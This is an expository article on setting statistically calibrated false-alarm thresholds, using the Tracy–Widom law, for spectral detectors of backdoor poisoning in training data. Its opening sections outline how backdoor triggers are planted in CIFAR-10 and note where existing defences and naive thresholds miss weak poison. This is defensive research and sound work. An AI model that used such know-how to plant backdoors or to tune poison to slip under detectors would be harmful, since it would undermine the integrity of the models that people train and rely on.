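# Tracy–Widom fluctuations and false-alarm thresholds for spectral poison detectors

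## What the test decides and the background it needs

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training set. In a backdoor attack, a form of data poisoning, the attacker adds training examples that carry a small mark (the trigger) and a wrong label the attacker has chosen. The trained network then behaves normally until the trigger appears. Spectral poison detectors search for such examples using the spectrum (the eigenvalues and eigenvectors) of the covariance matrix of a network's internal features. The largest eigenvalue can serve as a test statistic, since a value too large for clean data suggests that a second group of examples is mixed in with the ordinary ones. The threshold for "too large" has to come from how this eigenvalue behaves on clean data.

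The standard version of the problem comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). The attacker can alter the training data and knows the network's architecture and training method, but the user does the training. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. For example, 250 or 500 pictures of aeroplanes were each given a mark as small as a single coloured pixel, labelled "bird" and added to the training set. Often 250 were enough for the network to put about 90% of marked test images in the attacker's class. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed at 92–93%, the same as for a network trained on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the attack.

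The defender has n training examples from one class, such as all those labeled "bird". The defender runs each example through the trained network and records the activations of a late layer, giving p numbers per example, called its features. The test decides whether the n feature vectors come from one population or include a poisoned group. Identifying the poisoned examples is a separate, harder problem. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes the same distinction for a model's weights rather than its features, treating naming the trigger as the hard problem and checking whether a backdoor exists as what an auditor of many models would do first.

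Tran and colleagues also ran their method directly on the pixels and found the signal too weak, which is why the features matter. They argue that the trigger predicts the label very well, so training pushes the network to amplify it.

### Covariance, bulk and edge

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the feature vectors and x̄ for their mean. The sample covariance matrix is

S = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

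The covariance matrix S has p rows and p columns, with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere. For any direction v of unit length, vᵀSv is the variance of the data along v. An eigenvector of S is a direction that S scales without rotating, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which equals the variance along that direction. The top eigenvalue λ₁ is the largest variance the data have in any direction.

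Predicting how λ₁ behaves on clean data requires a null model, a description of clean data precise enough to compute with. The simplest is white noise, in which the features are independent Gaussians with the same variance σ², the noise level. The population covariance matrix, which an infinite sample would give, is then σ² times the identity, so all its eigenvalues equal σ².

The eigenvalues of S do not all equal σ², even when n is large. With n = 5,000 examples, p = 512 features and σ² = 1, the sample variance along a direction fixed before looking at the data is close to 1, with a standard deviation of about √(2/n) = 0.02. But λ₁ is the largest sample variance along any direction in the 512-dimensional space. That direction is chosen using the data, so it is one where chance has made the variance large, and λ₁ comes out near 1.74. By the same reasoning, the smallest eigenvalue is near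 0.46.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, illustrate the effect with 1,000 samples of 500 independent features. Many eigenvalues lie far above 1 and many far below, and someone who saw only that profile could easily conclude that the data had structure. The limiting shape of the histogram is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which dates from 1967. If n and p both grow while γ = p/n stays fixed at a value no larger than 1, the eigenvalues of unit white noise fill a band with density

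f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ), where λ± = (1 ± √γ)².

This band is the bulk, and its upper end λ₊ is the bulk edge. A noise level of σ² scales the whole band by σ². In the running example γ = 0.1024 and √γ = 0.32, so the edge is 1.32² ≈ 1.742.

The edge depends heavily on the layer the defender picks. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), a later defence against the same kind of attack, used 4,096-dimensional features with the same 5,000 examples per class. This gives γ = 0.82, and the edge for pure noise of unit variance would be about 3.63. An eigenvalue of 3 would therefore be within the noise range in that layer, but a clear outlier in the 512-feature one.

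The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the histogram of all the eigenvalues, and moving one of 512 would barely change it. A separate theorem shows that the largest eigenvalue converges to the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. At finite n, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around that edge, and the Tracy–Widom law describes these fluctuations.

### Why a poisoned group raises one eigenvalue

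Suppose a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, and the mean feature vector of the poisoned group differs from the clean mean by a vector Δ. The mean of the whole class then lies at εΔ from the clean mean. Measured from the class mean, the clean group sits at −εΔ and the poisoned group at (1 − ε)Δ. Each group contributes its own internal covariance, Σ_D for the clean examples and Σ_W for the poisoned ones, plus the square of its offset:

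- clean examples, with weight 1 − ε: Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ
- poisoned examples, with weight ε: Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ

The weighted offsets add up to (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε), so the covariance of the mixture is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

Tran and colleagues use this identity in their proofs. If both groups are white noise of level σ² around their own means, the first two terms collapse to σ² times the identity. The matrix ΔΔᵀ stretches one direction only, that of Δ itself. Along it the variance is σ² + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and in every other direction it remains σ². In units of the noise level, the population covariance has a single raised eigenvalue, the spike:

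ℓ = 1 + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ².

A population covariance with all but a few eigenvalues equal is called a spiked model. *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by the statistician Iain Johnstone and gives principal components analysis as the motivation.

Some numbers show how the formula behaves. Let 250 of the 5,000 examples be poisoned, so ε = 0.05, and let the shift have length 5σ. Then ℓ = 1 + 0.0475 × 25 ≈ 2.19. The limit formula that Bandeira and colleagues derive for spiked data puts the top sample eigenvalue near 2.38, well clear of the edge at 1.742. (A spike must pass a critical size, 1.32 in this example, before it produces a separate eigenvalue at all.)

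That shift would be nearly undetectable by other means. Spread evenly over 512 features, it moves each feature of the poisoned group by 0.22 standard deviations. Vector length doesn't separate the groups well either, since the squared distance from the clean mean, in units of σ², averages 512 for clean vectors, with a standard deviation of 32, and 537 for poisoned ones. Along the direction of Δ, however, the group means are five standard deviations apart. Tran and colleagues saw the same contrast in real features, where the lengths of clean and poisoned vectors overlapped substantially but projections onto the top direction of the covariance separated them.

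For small ε, the spike ℓ depends on roughly ε‖Δ‖², so a smaller fraction needs a larger shift to produce the same ℓ. A group of 25 examples needs a shift about three times as long as a group of 250. Papers may define ε differently. Hayase and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean examples in the target class, so their 5% means 250 poisoned examples added to 5,000 clean ones. The fraction in the formula is 250/5,250, or about 4.8%.

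Any two subgroups with different means produce the same term, whether or not one of them is malicious. The factor ε(1 − ε) is largest at an even split, where it is 0.25. A clean class split evenly between two kinds of image, with the same distance between their means, would have a spike more than five times as far above 1 as the 5% poisoned group produces. An outlier eigenvalue is evidence of a departure from the null model, and poison is one possible cause.

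### The spectral-signatures algorithm

Tran and colleagues built a defence on this effect. It takes as input the training set, an untrained network and an upper bound ε on the number of poisoned examples. Here ε is a count, whereas above it was a fraction. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train the network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. For each label in turn, compute the feature vectors of all examples with that label. The reported experiments use the second-to-last residual unit of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier.
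3. Subtract the mean vector and stack the centred vectors into a matrix.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of this matrix, which is the top eigenvector of S.
5. Give each example an outlier score, the square of its centred vector's projection onto v.
6. Remove the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores.
7. Once every label has gone through steps 2 to 6, retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

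Step 6 relies on a separation lemma. If neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, and ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε with ε again a fraction, then some cut-off on the projection leaves less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. At ε = 0.05 the condition requires a shift of about 11σ, or a spike of 6.7. The constants were not optimised, so the true requirement may be milder. Even so, 6.7 is far above the 2.19 of the earlier example, which suggests that a defender can often detect a group at a spike too small to separate its members cleanly from the rest.

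In their experiments with 250 poisoned images, one pass of removal left between 0 and 24 of them in the training set in most runs, and 57 in the worst run in the main results. After retraining, the error on marked test images was close to that of a network trained without poison.

But the procedure cannot conclude that a class is clean. The user sets the bound ε, and step 6 removes 1.5ε examples from every class, however low their scores are. With a bound of 250, that is 375 images per class, or 3,750 across CIFAR-10. If the data set contains no poison, all 3,750 are clean images, which make up 7.5% of the training set. If one class contains 250 poisoned images and the algorithm catches them all, it still discards 3,500 clean ones.

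For every class, the sum of the scores divided by n − 1 is exactly the top eigenvalue λ₁, so the algorithm can compute λ₁ from scores it already has. Step 6 discards this information because it uses only the ranking of the scores, which would be the same if every score were ten times larger.

Removing examples did little harm to accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the networks retrained after removal scored between 92.2% and 93.0% on ordinary test images, against 92.67% for one trained on clean data. But when Hayase and colleagues reran the defence with varying amounts of poison, they found that with 64 to 256 poisoned examples it removed clean images and left the backdoor more effective than with no defence. The defence also removes the same number of examples whether or not the data is poisoned, so a user can't use it to judge whether to trust a data supplier.

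The dependence on a known poisoning rate has drawn criticism too. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, call it impractical because real defenders are unlikely to know the rate. They instead remove a fixed 10% or 15% of the data, which avoids guessing the poisoning rate but still deletes examples from a clean data set. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a method for unlearning backdoors, flags examples whose scores are significantly above the mean. Such a rule always flags some examples in white noise, where the scores behave like λ₁ times the square of a standard normal variable. About 4.6% of them exceed four times the mean, which is some 230 examples in a clean class of 5,000.

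### The test

The test reports an outlier when λ₁ exceeds a threshold t. This is Roy's largest root test. Under the null hypothesis every population eigenvalue is 1, and under the alternative the largest is above 1, as *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (2016) sets out for principal components.

*Roy's Largest Root Test Under Rank-One Alternatives* (Johnstone and Nadler, 2013) defines two probabilities that describe how good the rule is. The false-alarm rate α is the probability that λ₁ exceeds t when the null model holds. Power is the probability that λ₁ exceeds t when a signal is present, which here means a poisoned group. Raising t lowers both probabilities. The false-alarm rate depends only on the null model, so a defender can fix it in advance without guessing anything about the attacker. Power depends on ε and Δ as well as on n and p.

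The test uses the largest eigenvalue rather than a summary of all 512 because a shifted group raises only one of them. According to Johnstone and Nadler, who draw on older simulation studies, Roy's test is the most powerful of the common tests when the alternative has rank one, as ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ does. In one of their own simulations, which compared the means of six groups of 20 samples at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the largest root had power 0.64 and a test based on all the eigenvalues had 0.47. That simulation had six variables and known group membership, so the size of the advantage may differ with 512 features and an unknown group, but a sum over all eigenvalues still dilutes a signal confined to one. An attacker who spreads the poison over several directions weakens the advantage.

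A cut-off chosen without reference to the null distribution can easily produce false alarms. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, two of six clean models scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the detection threshold, apparently because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms and kept every detection in that run.

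Setting the threshold t at the bulk edge, the obvious choice for feature covariances (1.742 in the running example), does not let the defender choose the false-alarm rate. In a finite data set, the λ₁ of a clean class scatters around the edge, so a clean class can exceed the threshold by chance. Bandeira and colleagues judge the equivalent rule, which counts every eigenvalue beyond the edge as signal, often too simplistic because real data sets are finite, the noise may have different variances in different directions, and its distribution may be unknown or non-Gaussian.

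## How far a clean top eigenvalue strays from the bulk edge

The scatter of a clean λ₁ around the bulk edge is easy to mistake for a signal. Johnstone, in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* (2006), gives an example with 10 samples of 10 features, so γ = 1 and the edge is at 4. The top eigenvalue is 4.25. White noise exceeds this value about 6% of the time, so the evidence against white noise is too weak by the usual 5% standard. But three simulated sets of white noise of the same size gave 2.91, 3.40 and 3.50, which makes 4.25 look like a real departure. Calculating the 6% requires the distribution of λ₁ under the null model.

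### Why the fluctuations shrink like n^(−2/3)

A rough count gives the scale. Take white noise of unit variance and look just below the edge, at a distance x from it. There the Marchenko–Pastur density is approximately

f ≈ √x / (πγ^(3/4)(1 + √γ)²).

The density falls to zero as a square root at the edge, so the share of eigenvalues within a distance d of the edge is proportional to d^(3/2). The largest eigenvalue should sit roughly where that share is 1/p, or one eigenvalue out of p. This makes d proportional to p^(−2/3), and therefore to n^(−2/3) when γ is fixed. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, gives this argument, and *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) uses a similar one for symmetric matrices.

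Keeping the constants gives

d ≈ 2.81 × (1 + √γ)^(4/3) γ^(−1/6) n^(−2/3).

In the running example, with 5,000 examples and 512 features, d is about 0.020. The bulk is 1.28 wide, so its neighbouring eigenvalues are on average only 0.0025 apart.

Ordinary averages fluctuate more than the top eigenvalue. The sample variance along a direction fixed in advance has mean one, and its standard deviation, 0.02 in the running example, shrinks like n^(−1/2). The standard deviation of λ₁ in the same data is about 0.009, less than half as much, even though λ₁ is 1.74 times as large. Johnstone's 2001 paper makes the same comparison for unnormalised quantities. A sum of n independent positive terms grows like n with a standard deviation of order √n, whereas the top eigenvalue of XᵀX grows like p with a standard deviation of order only p^(1/3).

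Johnstone's 2006 review attributes the tighter clustering to repulsion between eigenvalues. For white noise, the joint probability density of the eigenvalues contains the product of all the differences |λᵢ − λⱼ|. This product is close to zero whenever two eigenvalues nearly coincide, so each eigenvalue's neighbours restrict its movement. Repulsion therefore keeps the histogram in place while the last eigenvalue moves, as the count above assumes.

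The n^(−2/3) rate assumes that p grows in proportion to n. A defender usually has a fixed layer and can only add examples, which lowers γ and makes the fluctuations of λ₁ shrink more slowly than that rate. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 examples at p = 512 shrinks them by a factor of 2.4, compared with 2.5 if p had also quadrupled and 2 for an ordinary average.

### The limit theorem

Suppose the n feature vectors are independent draws of Gaussian white noise with known noise level σ². Write m = n − 1 and define

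μ = (√(m − 1) + √p)² / m,

τ = (√(m − 1) + √p) · (1/√(m − 1) + 1/√p)^(1/3) / m.

Johnstone proved that, as n and p grow with their ratio tending to a constant, the distribution of

(λ₁/σ² − μ) / τ

converges to a fixed distribution, the Tracy–Widom law F₁. The number μ is the centre, and τ is the Tracy–Widom unit when σ² = 1.

The two subtractions of 1 have different origins. Johnstone's result is for XᵀX, without division by n, and for data whose mean is known to be zero. Subtracting the sample mean reduces the effective sample size by one, so m = n − 1 replaces his n. He also replaces his n with n − 1 inside the square roots, an adjustment that came out of the proof and noticeably improves the approximation at small n. In the running example, μ = 1.7422 and τ = 0.00724. The centre μ is only a fortieth of a Tracy–Widom unit below the edge of 1.7424, so the two are nearly interchangeable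 at this size.

For large n, the unit τ approaches (1 + √γ)^(4/3) γ^(−1/6) n^(−2/3), the same expression as in the rough count apart from the constant 2.81. The unit depends only weakly on layer width. Going from 512 to 4,096 features roughly doubles the edge but raises τ only from 0.0072 to 0.0083.

Johnstone's theorem covers any fixed ratio of n to p, because the case p > n follows by swapping n and p. El Karoui's *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* (2008) shows that the same centring and scaling work even when p/n tends to zero or infinity. Soshnikov's *A Note on Universality of the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalues* relaxes the Gaussian assumption to some extent for nearly square data matrices.

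### Where the law came from, and its two versions

Craig Tracy and Harold Widom first found the law for the largest eigenvalue of the random symmetric matrices that physicists use to model the energy levels of heavy nuclei. *Level-Spacing Distributions and the Airy Kernel* (1994) covers matrices with complex entries, and *On Orthogonal and Symplectic Matrix Ensembles* (1996) covers matrices with real entries. Kurt Johansson proved the limit for complex covariance matrices in 2000 while studying a model of random growth, and Johnstone proved the real case in 2001.

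The Tracy–Widom distribution is different for real data (F₁) and complex data (F₂). The joint density of the eigenvalues contains the differences |λᵢ − λⱼ| raised to the power 1 for real data and 2 for complex data. Eigenvalues therefore repel each other less in real data, and the top eigenvalue varies more. *The Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in the Gaussian Ensembles* (Tracy and Widom, 2000) gives a mean of −1.207 and a standard deviation of 1.268 for F₁, compared with −1.771 and 0.902 for F₂.

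Network features are real numbers, so a detector needs F₁ rather than F₂, which applies to complex data. The two are easy to confuse because software often offers both, and Johansson's centre and scale for complex data are almost the same as Johnstone's for real data. A threshold set at the upper 1% point of F₂, about 0.48, gives a false alarm on nearly 10% of real white-noise classes.

### The formula for F₁

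The distribution function, the probability that the rescaled top eigenvalue is at most s, is

F₁(s) = exp{ −½ ∫ₛ^∞ [q(x) + (x − s) q(x)²] dx }.

Here q is the solution of the Painlevé II equation, q″ = xq + 2q³, that behaves like the Airy function Ai(x) when x is large and positive. The Airy function solves the same equation without the cubic term, y″ = xy. It decays very quickly for positive x, so q is small there and the cubic term hardly matters. For negative x the Airy function oscillates, but q grows like √(−x/2) as x → −∞.

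The integral runs over everything to the right of the threshold s, and F₁(s) is the exponential of minus half of it. As s increases, the integral leaves out more of the region where q is large, so it shrinks and F₁ rises from near 0 towards 1. The formula has no adjustable parameters. Everything specific to a data set enters through the centre μ, the unit τ and the noise level σ².

The right tail, the only part a detector uses, has a simpler approximation. There q is close to the Airy function and the remaining terms nearly cancel, which leaves

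1 − F₁(s) ≈ ½ ∫ₛ^∞ Ai(x) dx.

This gives 0.0499 at s = 0.979 and 0.0100 at s = 2.023, where the exact values are 0.05 and 0.01. Anyone with an Airy function routine can check a tabulated threshold this way.

### The shape of the law

Most clean data sets have a top eigenvalue below the centre μ, since F₁ has a mean of about −1.21 and a median of −1.27. *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues* (Ma, 2012) lists the upper 10%, 5% and 1% points of F₁ as 0.450, 0.979 and 2.023, and the lower 1% point as −3.895. In the running example, the λ₁ of a clean class averages about 1.733 with a standard deviation of 0.009, and lies between 1.714 and 1.757 for 98% of clean classes.

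The law is skewed to the right, with skewness 0.293. Johnstone shows that the density decays like exp(−(2/3)s^(3/2)) on the right and like exp(−|s|³/24) on the left, so very low values are much rarer than very high ones. Tracy and Widom describe a physical picture that helps explain why. The eigenvalues have the same joint distribution as electric charges of the same sign on a line, which repel one another while an outside force holds them together. λ₁ can land far above the edge if one charge moves outwards, but it lands far below only if all the charges near the edge crowd together, which is much less likely.

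The skew also sets F₁ apart from the standard theory of extremes. The maximum of many independent variables follows one of three laws (Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull), and *Right tail expansion of Tracy-Widom beta laws* (2011) points out that strongly correlated eigenvalues obey a very different one. If the 512 eigenvalues were independent draws from the Marchenko–Pastur density, the largest would also lie at a distance of order p^(−2/3) from the edge, but always below it. The lecture notes describe the Tracy–Widom law as, in a sense, the analogue of the normal distribution in a central limit theorem for dependent variables.

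The theorem describes the limit as n and p go to infinity, and the evidence that it works at realistic sizes comes from simulation. Johnstone drew 10,000 white-noise data sets at each of several sizes. With 400 samples of 100 features, 95.7% of the rescaled top eigenvalues fell below the upper 5% point of F₁ and 99.2% below the upper 1% point. With only 5 samples of 5 features, the figures were still 94.8% and 98.8%. The left tail fits much worse at that size, with none of the 10,000 draws below the lower 1% point, but a detector doesn't use the left tail. Ma ran similar simulations with 40,000 draws per size, using refined centring constants, and got 95.1% and 99.0% for 400 samples of 100 features. All these simulations used Gaussian white noise, so they don't show whether a detector's features look like white noise.

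### Using the edge as a threshold

A clean λ₁ falls below its centre with probability F₁(0) ≈ 0.83, so a rule that flags every class whose top eigenvalue exceeds the edge raises a false alarm on about 17% of clean classes. The Airy approximation gives this rate as 1/6, which is half the area under the Airy function to the right of zero (exactly 1/3). For the running example, the refined constants bring the rate closer to 16%. On a clean data set with ten classes, a defender would expect one or two alarms.

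Collecting more data does not stop a clean λ₁ from crossing the edge. As n and p grow, the distance between a typical λ₁ and the edge shrinks, but the spread of λ₁ shrinks at the same rate, so the probability of crossing tends to 17%.

Adding a fixed safety margin makes the false-alarm rate depend on class size. Suppose the defender flags any λ₁ more than 1% above the edge. With 5,000 examples and 512 features, the margin is 2.4 Tracy–Widom units, and about 0.5% of clean classes exceed it. With 500 examples and still 512 features, the Tracy–Widom unit is more than five times as large, so the 1% margin is only one unit, and nearly 5% of clean classes exceed it.

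The choice of threshold affects whether a detector catches poison that lifts λ₁ only slightly above the edge, and how often a defender investigates a clean class. The poisoned group of 250 in the earlier example pushes λ₁ nearly 90 Tracy–Widom units above the centre, so any sensible threshold catches it.

Johnstone applied the Tracy–Widom law to 162 recordings of the speech sound "dcl" by about 50 men, each recording summarised by 256 numbers. Three eigenvalues stood far above the rest. The fourth to the twelfth also looked too high compared with the Marchenko–Pastur law, but that law does not indicate how much scatter to expect, so he could not tell whether the excess was real. Under the Tracy–Widom law, with the noise level estimated from the remaining eigenvalues, the upper 1% point for the fourth eigenvalue was about 1,768 (in his unnormalised units), and the observed value was 3,447.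 He concluded that the excess was a genuine departure from equal variances. Nobody had tampered with the recordings, so ordinary data can also be far outside the white-noise model.

### What a "three sigma" rule gets wrong

A defender who knows the mean and standard deviation of λ₁ on clean data, from simulation or a table, may set the threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations. For a Gaussian variable, that gives a false-alarm rate of 0.135%. The right tail of F₁ decays more slowly than a Gaussian tail, because doubling the distance s multiplies the exponent by about 2.8 instead of 4. The table gives the number of false alarms per million clean classes for thresholds at several distances above the mean.

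| Standard deviations above the mean | Position in Tracy–Widom units | False alarms per million if λ₁ were Gaussian | False alarms per million under F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 22,800 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 1,350 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 3.87 | 32 | 290 |
| 5 | 5.13 | 0.3 | 17 |

The error is modest at common false-alarm rates. A threshold set for 1% false alarms under the Gaussian assumption gives about 1.6%. The error grows quickly as the intended rate falls, and at five standard deviations the true rate is nearly 60 times the intended one.

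The far end of the table needs caution, because a simulation with 10,000 or 40,000 draws cannot check a probability of 17 in a million. Ma's theorem bounds the approximation error by a constant times min(n, p)^(−2/3) exp(−s/2), but this bound shrinks more slowly than the tail of F₁, so at large s the allowed error can exceed the probability being approximated. Thresholds for extremely low false-alarm rates therefore rely on the limit law more than the published checks justify.

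A larger mistake is to take sigma from the sampling error of an ordinary variance. A direction with variance 1.742, measured on 5,000 samples, has a standard error of about 0.035. Setting the threshold three standard errors above the edge puts it at 1.847, more than 14 Tracy–Widom units above the centre. The top eigenvalue of white noise almost never gets that high, so the rule seems safe when tested on clean data. But the upper 1% point is 1.757, so the defender misses every outlier between 1.757 and 1.847. A spike of ℓ = 1.5 falls in this range, since it puts the top eigenvalue near 1.81.

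## Computing a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate

The upper 1% point of 1.757 follows from the Tracy–Widom law if clean features are Gaussian white noise and the defender knows the noise level σ².

1. Choose the false-alarm rate α before looking at λ₁.
2. Subtract the class mean from every feature vector, form S with the divisor m = n − 1, and compute its top eigenvalue λ₁.
3. Compute the centre and the Tracy–Widom unit:

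   μ = (√(m − ½) + √(p − ½))² / m,

   τ = (√(m − ½) + √(p − ½)) · (1/√(m − ½) + 1/√(p − ½))^(1/3) / m.

4. Find the point s_α that a variable with distribution F₁ exceeds with probability α.
5. Report an outlier if λ₁ is greater than t = σ²(μ + τ s_α).

The defender can also compute a p-value, 1 − F₁(s), where s = (λ₁/σ² − μ)/τ. This is the probability that clean data give a top eigenvalue at least as large as the one observed. The detector raises an alarm at level α exactly when the p-value is below α, and the p-value also shows how close the decision was.

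Replacing n with n − 1 in step 2 is exact for Gaussian noise. If the data are a table with one row per example, a rotation can combine the n rows into n new ones, the first of which is √n times the mean. The other n − 1 rows are then independent white noise, and the centred data depend only on them.

Some software divides by n instead of n − 1, which makes λ₁ slightly too small for these formulas. With 5,000 examples and 512 features, the mismatch is only 0.05 Tracy–Widom units. With 500 examples it is 0.2 units, enough to lower a 5% false-alarm rate to below 4%.

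Step 3 uses Ma's constants, which differ from Johnstone's only under the square roots, where Johnstone has m − 1 and p. Ma's constants are symmetric in m and p, so you don't need to swap the two when a layer has more features than examples.

### The running example in full

Take n = 5,000, p = 512 and σ² = 1, so that m = 4,999.

- √(m − ½) = 70.7001 and √(p − ½) = 22.6164, which add up to 93.3164.
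- The centre is μ = 93.3164² / 4,999 = 1.7419.
- The reciprocals of the two roots add up to 0.058360, and the cube root of this is 0.38789.
- The Tracy–Widom unit is τ = 93.3164 × 0.38789 / 4,999 = 0.00724.

The upper 5%, 1% and 0.1% points of F₁ are 0.979, 2.023 and 3.272. Multiplying each by τ and adding μ gives the thresholds in the first row of the table. The other rows repeat the calculation for the 4,096-feature layer that Hayase and colleagues used, and for a small class of 500 examples.

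| Examples × features | Centre μ | Unit τ | Threshold at 5% | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 × 512 | 1.7419 | 0.00724 | 1.7490 | 1.7566 | 1.7656 |
| 5,000 × 4,096 | 3.6293 | 0.00835 | 3.6375 | 3.6462 | 3.6567 |
| 500 × 512 | 4.0479 | 0.0402 | 4.0873 | 4.1293 | 4.1795 |

For a noise level other than 1, the defender multiplies the whole row by σ².

For 5,000 examples of 512 features, lowering the false-alarm rate α from 5% to 0.1% raises the threshold by less than 1%, from 1.749 to 1.766. The stricter test therefore changes the verdict only for classes whose λ₁ falls between these two values.

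Because the band is so narrow, small numerical errors matter. Rounding the 1% threshold of 1.7566 up to 1.76 lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.4%, and rounding it down to 1.75 raises the rate to about 4%. In practice, defenders have to estimate the noise level, and a 1% error in that estimate shifts the threshold by more than the width of the band.

### Why subtracting one half reduces the error

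With Johnstone's constants, the error of the Tracy–Widom approximation is of order min(n, p)^(−1/3). Ma proved that the corrections of 1/2 reduce it to order min(n, p)^(−2/3). With 512 features and at least as many samples, these powers are 1/8 and 1/64, but they omit constant factors, and the actual errors are much smaller than either. The proof requires the smaller dimension to be even and different from the larger one, but Ma's simulations show the same accuracy when it is odd or the two are equal.

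Most of the difference comes from the centre. Before the division by m, Johnstone's centre is higher than Ma's by about

(m − p) / (2√(mp)).

This gap depends only on the ratio of m to p, so it stays the same as the data set grows in proportion. The Tracy–Widom unit on the same scale grows like n^(1/3), so the error in Johnstone's version, which is the gap measured in Tracy–Widom units, shrinks like n^(−1/3). In the running example the gap is 1.40 and the unit is 36.2, so the old centre is 0.039 units too high. A threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gives about 4.7%. The gap is zero when m = p, and Ma found neither set of constants better in the square cases.

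The proof shows why Ma's centre is better. The probability that λ₁ stays below a given value equals the square root of a determinant built from two functions. Both come from Laguerre polynomials, a classical family associated with the eigenvalue density of white noise. Near the bulk edge both functions approach the Airy function, which is why F₁ appears in the limit. But they change from oscillation to decay at points about n^(−1/3) Tracy–Widom units apart, so no single centre fits both.

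Ma's centre fits one of the functions to within order n^(−2/3) and leaves the other slightly displaced. The displacement enters the formula in two places, where its leading effects have opposite signs and cancel, leaving an error of order n^(−2/3).

El Karoui (2006), in *A Rate of Convergence Result for the Largest Eigenvalue*, had already reached the same rate for complex data by choosing a compromise centre that makes the errors of the two functions offset each other. El Karoui compares the result with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the error of the normal approximation to an average of n terms by order n^(−1/2). The Tracy–Widom approximation converges unusually fast by that standard.

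### How accurate the thresholds are in simulation

Ma ran the white-noise simulations with both sets of constants. The table gives the share of draws below the upper 5% point of F₁. This share should be 95%, and the simulation error is about ±0.2 percentage points.

| Samples × features | Below the 5% point, Ma's constants | Below the 5% point, Johnstone's constants | False alarms with Johnstone's constants |
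|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| 100 × 25 | 95.0% | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 95.2% | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| 500 × 5 | 95.5% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 5,000 × 5 | 95.3% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

When there are more examples than features, the old constants consistently put the threshold too high, so the test raises fewer false alarms than the defender chose to allow and misses some weak signals that a lower threshold would catch. The effect grows with the ratio of examples to features. With 500 examples and 5 features, the false-alarm rate is 3.1% at a nominal 5% and 0.6% at a nominal 1%.

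Ma also shows the effect on real data, the marks of 88 students in five subjects. A test of whether the fourth eigenvalue was too large to come from noise gave a p-value of 0.037 with the old constants and 0.024 with the new ones. The choice of constants matters much less for a layer of several hundred features, as the 4.7% in the running example shows, but the better constants take no extra computation.

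No published simulation covers 5,000 × 512, but a formula for the remaining error does. Bornemann (2024), in *Asymptotic Expansions of the Limit Laws of Gaussian and Laguerre (Wishart) Ensembles*, expands the distribution of λ₁ around its limit. With the halves in place, the expansion runs in powers of

h = ¼ (1/√(m − ½) + 1/√(p − ½))^(4/3),

which is of order min(n, p)^(−2/3). Without them, terms of order n^(−1/3) would appear as well. For real data the expansion begins

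P(λ₁/σ² ≤ μ + τs) ≈ F₁(s) + h · [ ((r − 3)/5) F₁″(s) − ((2r − 1)/5) s² F₁′(s) ],

where r = 4 / [(√(m − ½) + √(p − ½)) (1/√(m − ½) + 1/√(p − ½))] encodes the shape of the data table and equals 1 when it is square.

In the running example, where h is 0.0057 and r is 0.73, the correction gives true false-alarm rates of 4.98%, 0.997% and 0.1002% for the thresholds 1.7490, 1.7566 and 1.7656. The error from using the limit law is far smaller than the simulation error in Ma's table.

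Bornemann has proved the expansion only for complex data. For real data it rests on hypotheses, and Bornemann (2025), in *Asymptotic Expansions of Gaussian and Laguerre Ensembles at the Soft Edge III*, still calls it a conjecture. The evidence for it is good, though. A proven expansion of the eigenvalue density near the edge yields the same first two correction terms, and the formula closely matched a billion simulated draws at 40 × 10. For 20 × 5 and 500 × 5, the first correction term predicts that 95.4% and 95.5% of draws fall below the 5% point, the same percentages as in Ma's simulation.

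### Getting values of F₁

F₁ has no closed form, but there are several ways to evaluate it. Ma and colleagues wrote an R package, RMTstat, for this purpose. A defender without such a package can use an approximation by the engineer Marco Chiani. Chiani (2012), in *Distribution of the largest eigenvalue for real Wishart and Gaussian random matrices*, replaces the Tracy–Widom variable with a gamma variable shifted to the left:

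F₁(s) ≈ P(G ≤ s + 9.84801),

where G has a gamma distribution with shape k = 46.446 and scale θ = 0.186054. (Chiani calls the shift α, which here denotes the false-alarm rate.) These three numbers give the gamma variable the same mean, variance and skewness as F₁. The skewness fixes k, the standard deviation then fixes θ, and the mean fixes the shift. Gamma quantiles are available in any statistics library and in spreadsheets, so step 4 becomes a single function call. The quantile of G at 1 − α, minus 9.84801, is s_α.

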